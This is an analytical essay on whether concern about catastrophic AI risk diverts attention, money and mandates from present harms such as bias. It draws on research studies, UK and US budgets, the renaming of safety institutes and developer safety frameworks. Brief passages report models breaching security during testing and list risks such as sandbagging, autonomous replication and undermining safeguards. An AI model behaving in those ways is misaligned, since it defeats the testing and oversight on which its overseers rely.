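Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords matched most of the right papers but also many wrong ones, with false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. The model agreed with one human checker on 109 of 120 decisions and with another on 113.

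The language model only screened papers for inclusion. Keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety, ethics or mixed, and some keywords could belong to either field. For instance, "explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as safety.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two researchers from the same camp. The share was 73.5% among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving an ethics researcher. These figures correspond to a split, per 1,000 collaborations, of 469 within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one camp, so the preference for co-authors from the same camp is strong.

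However, that reconstruction does not account for the mixed authors, who make up just over half of the network. Roytburg and Miller appear to have either excluded them or assigned each of them to a camp. If they excluded them, the 83.1% covers only specialists and omits the people best placed to run a joint programme.

Some of their other findings show a smaller gap. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of this reliance on a few very prolific people would therefore exist without any divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected, so an ethics researcher was slightly closer to a typical safety researcher than to a typical ethics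 colleague.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of ethics and safety papers. Their ethics collection holds all 1,775 papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. Their safety collection holds 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and this time they included preprints. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement with the other field and again on combining the two fields' ideas. A score of 3 or more counted as high, so the two scores together give four modes. They left out 19 papers that had no full text.

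| | Low on combining ideas | High on combining ideas |
|---|---|---|
| **Low on engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High on engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

In compartmentalised coexistence, each side acknowledges the other but pursues its own agenda. Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together. Coexistence was more common in safety papers than in ethics papers (2.7% against 1.4%), and so was bridging (2.1% against 1.2%).

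Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scores for all 172 papers that the model first put in the three rare modes and for 100 of those it classed as disengaged. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures partly measure how persuasive the model was. The sample of disengaged papers was also small. If the model had misclassified 1% of the papers it called disengaged, that would be about 34 papers, more than half the number it classed as bridging, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of them more than a third of the time.

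Under the scoring rules, a paper that measured both a model's bias and its knowledge of pathogens could count as disengaged if it didn't argue that the two subjects were connected. Even so, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field, so the error would have to be very large for the two communities to be working together regularly.

The 163 papers in the rare modes are somewhat encouraging for a joint programme. About three-quarters of them, in each field, discuss what evidence a claim of safety needs, and researchers on both sides complain that benchmarks don't measure what their makers say they measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a shared account of what evaluations can prove is the largest opportunity for bridging. The papers are less encouraging about engineering, since none of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models resist attacks, while a fifth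 of the disengaged papers do. These shares are rough. A second language model sorted the 163 papers into themes, one of the two researchers labelled the topics of the whole collection by hand from titles and abstracts, and they didn't compare either set of labels with an independent judgement.

### What the critics could lose

Some ethics researchers question whether a system should exist at all, but a testing programme tends to start after somebody has decided to build it. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may not want to be included in evaluations, for example when inclusion requires collecting data about them. An auditor in a joint programme could report that a face recognition system works badly for a group, and the developer could respond by photographing more of the group's members, which would leave people who object to the surveillance worse off.

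Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data contain a faint sign of this dilution. Papers in the three rare modes raised discrimination and related harms as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42% to 50%, against 35%), but they worked on methods for making systems fairer less often (18% to 25%, against 30%). The individual differences could be due to chance. If they are real, joint work mentions discrimination without doing much about it.

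Companies could also use a joint programme as cover, and critics will notice that the three-layer plan came from Google DeepMind and that Kasirzadeh now has a post there as well as at Carnegie Mellon University. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, and Weidinger and colleagues give governments and other outsiders the leading role in assessing systemic impact. But because of them, outsiders should judge such a programme by whether its results on present harms ever delay a release.

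A single score would make it easier to hide poor results on one kind of harm behind good results on the other. Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark on which a model has to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and treat groups fairly. Suppose one model scores 95 for resisting attacks and 55 for fairness, while another scores 75 for both. Their averages are the same, although the first model treats some people much worse. Weidinger and colleagues warn that combined results can hide unequal performance in this way. Setting a separate minimum score for each kind of harm would avoid the problem.

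Testing cannot settle the two camps' disagreements about values, though. Filters for hateful language can remove a disproportionate amount of material from the groups they should protect. Publishing a model's weights makes misuse easier, but it also lets people who can't afford commercial AI use and inspect the model. A joint programme could measure both effects, but its members might still disagree about which matters more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against treating such differences as misunderstandings and producing a false consensus. *Measuring the Machine* argues that values enter even earlier, in the choice of what to measure. By its reasoning, two camps that agreed on a benchmark would already have settled part of their dispute, perhaps without noticing.

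### Attempts at coalition in 2025 and 2026

The clearest institutional attempt to combine safety and ethics is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new professional body. Roytburg and Miller praise it but point out that its call for papers still tends to put the two fields in separate tracks. They want joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint doctoral programmes and mixed teams that attack models to find their weaknesses.

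The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by Bengio, brought together people who disagree about catastrophic risk. Its contributors included Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report still concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. Including contributors with different views may therefore not be enough to change the agenda.

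Another collaboration is closer to a testing programme. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from universities, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. Margaret Mitchell, who objected to the 2023 pause letter, is also a co-author. The group recommends learning from medicine, where companies test a drug in stages before selling it and regulators collect reports of side effects afterwards. Reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, for example, led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. An AI developer could similarly use reports from chatbot users to improve the next test before release. The group also says that researchers need longer studies of people's relationships with AI than any yet published.

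That would be expensive. Running one standard set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the testers use their models for free. The tests were automated, so there were no volunteers to recruit or follow for months.

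## Whether attention, money and official mandates have moved

The diversion argument depends most on the premise that work on one kind of harm takes resources from work on the other. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics had assumed this without demonstrating it. The resources are public attention, money, and official mandates, meaning the subjects that governments tell their agencies to work on. One can change without the others. For example, voters may worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while the regulator responsible for it lacks the money to investigate.

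### Headlines about extinction and worry about bias

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of public attention. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, conducted between February and June 2024.

They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various catastrophes, present harms and benefits, how likely each was within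 ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should worry less about present harms than those who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone, so they adjusted for this. The table gives the main effects of reading the extinction headlines.

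| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
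| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of the dangers they described. In the first experiment, the headlines also made people slightly more worried about present harms. This fits Häggström's more hopeful scenario, in which alarm about one danger draws people to the whole subject.

Only one result, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, supports the diversion argument. The fall is larger than the effect of the extinction headlines in the third experiment, which raised belief in AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.31 on the same ten-point scale. But the third experiment was larger, with 4,800 people against 3,000, and the fall did not reappear. Judging from the published figures, the third experiment's estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4.

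The results of the second and third experiments differ by more than chance would usually produce, so differences in design may have contributed. Half the people in the second experiment were British, while everyone in the third was American. People in the second rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while people in the third rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi call their results on present harms mixed and say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

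Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because human extinction would be worse than biased software. Perhaps a scale from 1 to 10 is too narrow to show the difference, or perhaps people rated how real each danger felt to them.

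The experiments are limited as a test of the diversion argument. Participants read the headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey, so the results don't measure the effect of years of such coverage. They could also rate everything highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Critics usually complain that stories about extinction displace stories about discrimination. Comparing people who read extinction headlines with people who read nothing doesn't test that. Comparing them with people who read discrimination headlines would come closer. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, who don't set budgets.

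In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. The experiments support that limited claim. But Richards and colleagues had argued that prominent people draw everyone else's attention to a subject, and five headlines in a survey can't reproduce that effect.

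### Searches and summits

Google searches in 2023 showed little sign of distraction either. People searched for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" more often after that spring's open letters than between the launch of ChatGPT and the letters. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all critics of the extinction warnings, gained Twitter followers faster around the same time. However, ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, so searches for algorithmic bias might have risen even more without the letters.

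Governments' attention has shifted back and forth between present harms and catastrophic risks. The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought other international processes and national governments could handle better. That division of work is reasonable if those governments do their share.

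By February 2026 the emphasis had changed. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had just returned from a summit in India when he gave evidence recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said the conversation had moved from abstract, very long-term questions to people's daily experience, including child safety and violence against women and girls. He called the Bletchley discussion "very insular, elite", with about 250 people present compared with 250,000 in India. A minister has reasons to praise a summit he has just attended, but his account fits poorly with a steady shift in attention towards catastrophic risks.

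Attention shifted again in 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report from October 2026, links the new British spending to incidents that year in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic breached security during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. Officials were responding to events rather than being distracted by a story about the distant future.

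### What the UK pays for testing and for enforcement

Budgets are stronger evidence than headlines, and the British ones look lopsided. The government allotted £240 million to the AI Security Institute in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Ministers added £120 million in October 2026.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law in Great Britain, including against discrimination by computer systems. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said the government had set its budget at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties, and had kept it there since. She called this a 35% cut over ten years. Over the same period the EHRC took on new duties, such as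 overseeing companies' reports on the gender pay gap. Stephenson expected a small cost-of-living increase in the following financial year.

Spread over four years, the institute's £240 million would be £60 million a year, three and a half times the EHRC's annual budget. The extra £120 million would fund the EHRC for seven years.

The comparison both overstates and understates spending on present harms from AI. The EHRC's £17.1 million covers every kind of discrimination, from housing to disabled access, so it spends much less than that on AI. But other bodies also deal with present harms, and Computer Weekly (2026) counts at least 13 UK regulators with some responsibility for AI. One is Ofcom, which enforces online safety law and employs around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the committee. The AI Security Institute has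 just over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models by the spring of 2026, according to the *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026). A proper comparison would need the share of each regulator's budget that goes on AI.

The shortage at the EHRC has limited its work on AI. Smulian, in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*, reports that the government had asked regulators to apply five principles to AI, including fairness, without giving the EHRC extra money to do so. The commission therefore had no plans to write dedicated guidance on them. In 2024–25 it limited its AI work mainly to older and disabled people's access to local services online, recruitment software, and police use of facial recognition.

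Stephenson gave the committee an example of what goes wrong in less regulated areas. The tax authority, HMRC, tried to use data to find people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. She said that in 63% of the cases the person had not permanently left. Some might have flown out and come home over the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never boarded their flights. She also pointed out that British police first used live facial recognition in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it.

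Money for catastrophic testing did not cause the original cut to the EHRC's budget, though. In the Baring Foundation's *Reform and renewal of the Equality and Human Rights Commission*, published in March 2026, contributors blame austerity for a 76% fall in the EHRC's budget and a 62% fall in its staff since 2010. If the 76% is in cash terms, the budget was about £71 million in 2010 and had already dropped to £17.1 million by 2012. The decline since then has been due to inflation. The government didn't set up its AI Safety Institute until 2023.

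A weaker version of the diversion argument is still possible. A government with money to spend on AI might have restored some of the EHRC's budget if it had not been spending on more alarming risks. This seems unlikely, because the freeze had lasted more than a decade under governments with no AI testing programme to pay for. More money might not have been enough either. The foundation's contributors also describe weak leadership and institutional drift, and records released under freedom of information law indicate that the EHRC started no legal proceedings between 2019 and 2024.

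### The autumn 2026 Budget

The package of October 2026 is a better test than the EHRC's history, because ministers chose all of it at once, in the middle of public alarm about AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out the main items, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) adds them up. Of more than £700 million, at least £415 million went on security:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect them
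- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems
- £60 million for a "cyber shield" to improve national defences

Only the institute's share pays for testing models. The rest buys defences against epidemics and hackers, and those defences would be useful even if AI models never contributed to epidemics or hacking. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) mentions a further £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

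The rest of the package was mostly for industry, including British AI companies, chip design and regional growth. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, one of the present harms that worried participants in the Zurich experiments. Nothing on techUK's list funds audits of biased systems or the regulators who enforce equality law.

That fits the critics' picture, but the package never included money for fairness, so none could have moved elsewhere. Comparing security with growth is more telling. A government that left discrimination out of a Budget devoted to the economy and national defence may not have ranked it highly, whether or not anyone was talking about catastrophe.

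techUK, which speaks for the technology industry, had asked the government to give the institute more money and called the increase "a welcome win". OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the new biological laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These details support the industry-interest argument to a degree. Companies like official testing enough to lobby for it, at least in the voluntary form that Britain has. But techUK explained its request by the institute's technical expertise and its influence abroad, and nothing in its account suggests that it wanted the money taken from equality enforcement.

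### Grants to ethics groups

Private donors matter to the ethics tradition because many of its best-known groups are charities. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR also rose, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. The MacArthur Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $500,000 over two years in 2023. That November, ten large American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms, though they didn't say over how long.

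These groups did not lose their donors in the months after the extinction letters. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of the 2023 awards before the letters. The grants also involve only a handful of groups and end in 2023, well before the institutes' name changes and the warnings of 2026.

Total funding for the two fields would be weaker evidence than it seems that money has been diverted from present harms to catastrophic risk, because safety donors might otherwise have given to causes unrelated to AI. A clear case of diversion would be a foundation moving a programme's money from fairness audits to catastrophic risk. Tracking individual foundations from year to year would reveal such cases, if there are any.

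### How bias left the UK institute's remit

The strongest evidence for the critics is the UK government's statement that its AI Security Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025; it had been the AI Safety Institute. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, officials also said that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, and Kyle said that its work "won't change".

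Both statements could be true only if the institute had never focused on bias, and Kyle took that position ten days later. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work didn't centre on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start.

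Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he objected that the government had explicitly cut any attention to bias from the scope of its own institute, after committing to tackle such risks through that institute's work. Kyle's phrase "doesn't centre on" allows that the government's institute did some work on bias in the past. A list of its projects and staff in 2024 and 2025 would show how much it gave up.

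In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would instead deal with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and its work on AI assurance. He gave no budget for either. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, a minister told the Lords that the AI Security Institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. She also said where the research budget and the government's digital service would go, but the article does not mention the fairness work.

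The new remit covers both present harms and potential catastrophes. Alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, it includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have many victims. A new team was to work with the Home Office on AI-generated child abuse images. Kyle's change therefore gave some present harms more prominence but excluded discrimination. The police and security services deal with fraud, child abuse and terrorism, while discrimination is usually a matter for a regulator or a civil court.

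Both sides also claimed public support. Kyle wrote that the change met public expectations of "an organisation like the Institute". In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the objectors answered that the public did not want so narrow a focus. The Zurich ratings support the objectors in one respect, since people thought present harms more likely than catastrophes, but those ratings came from Americans. A person can also worry more about bias and still want a specialist agency to study weapons, as long as somebody else is dealing with bias.

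Both sides cited the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which covers established harms such as bias and loss of privacy as well as possible future ones. The objectors used it to show that AI systems already amplify social and political biases and cause discrimination, while Kyle used it to show that AI models might become dangerous without any human wrongdoing. The report's choice of risks evidently did not determine which risks the institute chose to address.

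### Checks before release and checks afterwards

The institute's mandate matters because it examines models before their public release, which Britain's ordinary regulators can't do in the same way. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether any of the three regulators at the February hearing could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, Stephenson said hers could not. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said companies must consult his office about high-risk uses of personal data but that it has no veto.

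Narayan later told the same committee that regulators mostly assess whether a system complies with the law after its release, while the institute assesses models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks. He mentioned one exception, the conditions the law places on automated decisions about people. So the dangers within the institute's remit get a voluntary check before release, while regulators mostly assess discrimination after someone has suffered it.

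The institute's checks can also miss harms that officials care about. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds tells a minister that the institute's analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should replace its voluntary approach. Dodds was arguing for stronger testing, and her example doesn't show that work on weapons left the institute too little time to study Grok.

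The government responded to such harms mainly with laws. It says in the annual report that in 2025–26 it made content about self-harm and suicide a priority offence under online safety law, took action against intimate deepfakes, and moved to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Narayan said he and the technology secretary had met bereaved families before some of these changes. Present harms therefore received a great deal of legislative time in the same year as the institute's budget settlement, but most of it went to children's safety and sexual abuse, and little to discrimination.

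The UK's proposed bill on advanced AI would fit the critics' case better. A witness told Parliament that ministers had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT, and complained that the government had announced no plans to address the wider range of current risks described in its own International AI Safety Report. These criticisms closely resemble Jack Stilgoe's warning about regulations for "a future fantasy". But the consultation on the bill was already late when the witness spoke, and the bill has not become law, so it has not displaced other legislation. At most, waiting for it may have given ministers an excuse for doing nothing else.

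### The American institute's change of name

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The full title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Its parent agency, NIST (2025), described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems.

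Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) connects the rebranding with the Trump administration's preference for innovation. The centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate systems for safety and vulnerabilities. Paulo Carvao (2025) went further in an opinion piece, saying the government had moved from a vision of AI governance that stresses long-term risk and public accountability to one that puts innovation, speed and competition between countries above everything else.

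The diversion argument has trouble explaining this case. It assumes that long-term risk and accountability compete with each other, but on Carvao's account both lost priority to economic competition. If concern about catastrophe had been holding back work on present harms, a government less concerned about catastrophe should have given those harms more attention. Critics could answer that CAISI kept the part of its job that resembles security testing. That is a fair point, but it leaves open whether fear of catastrophe or the administration's politics protected that part.

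### Telling diversion from politics

Governments may neglect discrimination because catastrophe has taken its place. They may also neglect it because enforcement costs money, because companies dislike it, or because ministers think that "bias" is a politically awkward word. Several British facts point to politics:

- Officials paired bias with freedom of speech in the sentence that excluded both. Free speech is a subject of political quarrels over how platforms and chatbots treat opinions, and nobody would confuse it with a rival technical programme.
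- The institute was about to get richer. Four months after ruling out bias, the government gave it £240 million, which could have paid for a small fairness team several times over.
- The same priorities appeared in an organisation that doesn't exist to test for catastrophes. In July 2025 ministers proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, as Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records. A member of the House of Lords later asked how the government would protect funding for its other research.

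Critics can reply that even if the motive was political, the idea of catastrophe helped officials justify the decision. Officials defended the exclusion of bias by saying that the institute would study "the most serious risks". Without catastrophic risks to point to, they would have had to explain to minority voters why discrimination was not serious, which is much harder. Talk of catastrophe could therefore have made the cut easier without causing it, and ending that talk might not bring the money back.

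The two explanations lead to different expectations, so records that already exist could help to separate them.

| Evidence to look for | If work on catastrophe diverted resources | If governments cut fairness work for political reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and projects at the institutes | People who worked on bias moved to weapons or loss of control | The work stopped, or never started, and nobody reassigned the people |
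| Advice to ministers before the changes of name | Officials said the institute lacked the capacity for both | Officials discussed controversy over bias, or relations with companies and allies |
| Fairness work that has nothing to do with AI | It continued as before | Ministers cut it at the same time |
| Countries with no programme on catastrophic risk | They kept their AI fairness work | They also cut it when their politics changed |
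| A fall in spending on catastrophic risk | Some of the money returned to present harms | Both kinds of work shrank together |

The British evidence on fairness work outside AI suggests that politics is the better explanation, because the EHRC's budget shrank for all its duties long before the institute existed. The American evidence on the last row also suggests this, if Carvao has read the change correctly. The first two rows would be the most informative, but they depend on documents that the governments hold, such as the papers Kyle received before his announcement in Munich.

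The EHRC's next budget settlement, due soon, will be a further test. When Stephenson spoke in February 2026, before the summer's incidents and the autumn's new money for AI security, the EHRC was expecting a small increase. If the settlement is smaller and ministers give the cost of AI security as the reason, the critics will have a specific case of diversion, with a date and an amount. If the budget stays near £17.1 million, that will be little evidence of diversion, because it was also flat when hardly anyone in government was thinking about AI.

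## What developers test for and what they leave out

Developers run most of the tests, and the best record of what they look for is their own safety frameworks and the reports they publish with new models. These reports, usually called model cards or system cards, give the results of whichever tests the company chose to disclose.

### The dangers on the companies' lists

Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed covered between two and four dangers, usually from this list:

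- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control, which includes models that automate AI research
- harmful manipulation of people

Only Google DeepMind covered all four. OpenAI divided loss of control most finely, into long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do), autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. Meta came closest to naming a present harm, because one of its catastrophic outcomes was widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. These were the 2025 frameworks, and OpenAI has since begun to redraft its own.

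Discrimination, sexual deepfakes and damage to users' mental health are missing from the list, and companies seldom explain their omissions. OpenAI and Meta do publish their criteria, which require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Stelling and colleagues object that neither company shows why the excluded dangers fail to meet them.

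OpenAI's criteria are a reasonable way to choose dangers that need a plan in advance, but they keep most present harms off the list, however well researchers document them. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is a plausible and measurable danger, and death is irreversible, but a hundred such deaths would still fall far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Hiring software that rejects too many women does its damage gradually, and a court can order compensation, so it would probably fail the last criterion.

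None of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already thought of. Amazon and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, mentioned only that manual attacks on their models may reveal new ones. Cohere, a Canadian developer, left out autonomous models, along with radiological and nuclear weapons, because it thought research on the likelihood of these risks was immature. A company could leave out many social harms for the same reason.

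### What release reports contain

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how much developers disclose about harms of the second kind. Between July and October 2025 they collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models. They also collected 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers. They scored each release report on seven subjects, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. The criteria differed slightly for cost and environmental impact, because companies report those as hardware and energy use.

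In the table, the last two columns follow from the quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues published.

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score, all reports | Average score, reports that covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
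| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Reuel and colleagues give an average of 0.77 for developers' own reporting and 2.64 for outsiders'. That comparison exaggerates the difference in care, because outside sources were included for having tested something, while developers' release reports counted even if they didn't cover the subject. Developers who reported on bias at all averaged about 2.1, so their most common failing is not reporting on it.

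The average score for bias also fell, from about 0.9 in 2022 and 2023 to about 0.6 in 2024 and the first nine months of 2025. The average for environmental cost fell from 1.7 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2023 and 0.2 in 2025. Some of the decline could come from a change in who was releasing models, since the data contain 17 models for 2022 and 74 for 2024. But Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines within single companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, including Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest. The bias average rose to 1.1 in the last quarter covered, though that quarter had only eleven models.

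Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored zero on all seven.

The study by Reuel and colleagues is limited because it scored what companies disclosed and didn't judge the quality of their tests. A company that ran good tests but kept the results private would score badly. The study's seven subjects also leave out damage to users' mental health. Some of the researchers belong to organisations whose models were in the data, such as Hugging Face, although Hugging Face's models averaged only 0.43.

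The most important limit for the diversion argument is that the study excludes joint reports with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, because those dealt with subjects like biosecurity. It therefore can't show whether companies that did more weapons testing disclosed less about bias. The dates offer a rough check. Most of the fall in environmental reporting had happened by 2023, before most companies had a framework, so catastrophic testing is an unlikely cause of it. The fall in reporting on bias fits the critics' account better, because it came in 2024, when many companies were writing their frameworks, though many other things also changed that year.

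### Why developers say so little

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One interviewee said developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or meet a legal requirement. The same person said companies consider bias to a reasonable extent but play it down "given the current political climate". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad.

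These motives also explain why sensitive content gets the most coverage. Corporate customers fear being embarrassed by a chatbot that produces hate speech, so companies' risk management already covers such content. Sensitive content is also easier to define than unfairness. Reuel and colleagues blame the gaps in testing for privacy and the treatment of data workers on a lack of reliable methods, while a non-profit developer blamed them on a lack of staff.

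Nobody Reuel and colleagues quote says that weapons testing used up the money. Ten people are a small sample, and some may not have known how their employers set budgets. Still, the motives they described would remain if the companies stopped testing for weapons. Reuel and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for developers who report bad results in good faith, standard templates, and more support for outside evaluators.

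But outsiders can't fill every gap. None of the later sources evaluated the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, because only the developer knows how many it used, where they live and what it paid them. Outside researchers also concentrate on popular models, mostly American and Chinese ones.

### Tests that expect a malicious user

Safety tests covered a narrow range before most of the frameworks existed. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, October 2023) summarised a Google DeepMind survey of the safety tests that researchers had applied to generative AI. Of these tests, 85.6% examined what a model could produce, 9.1% examined people's interaction with it, and 5.3% examined its wider effects on society. The first category, called capability, covers racist language as well as weapons. The figures therefore show that few testers had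 studied users or institutions, but not that most were looking for catastrophes.

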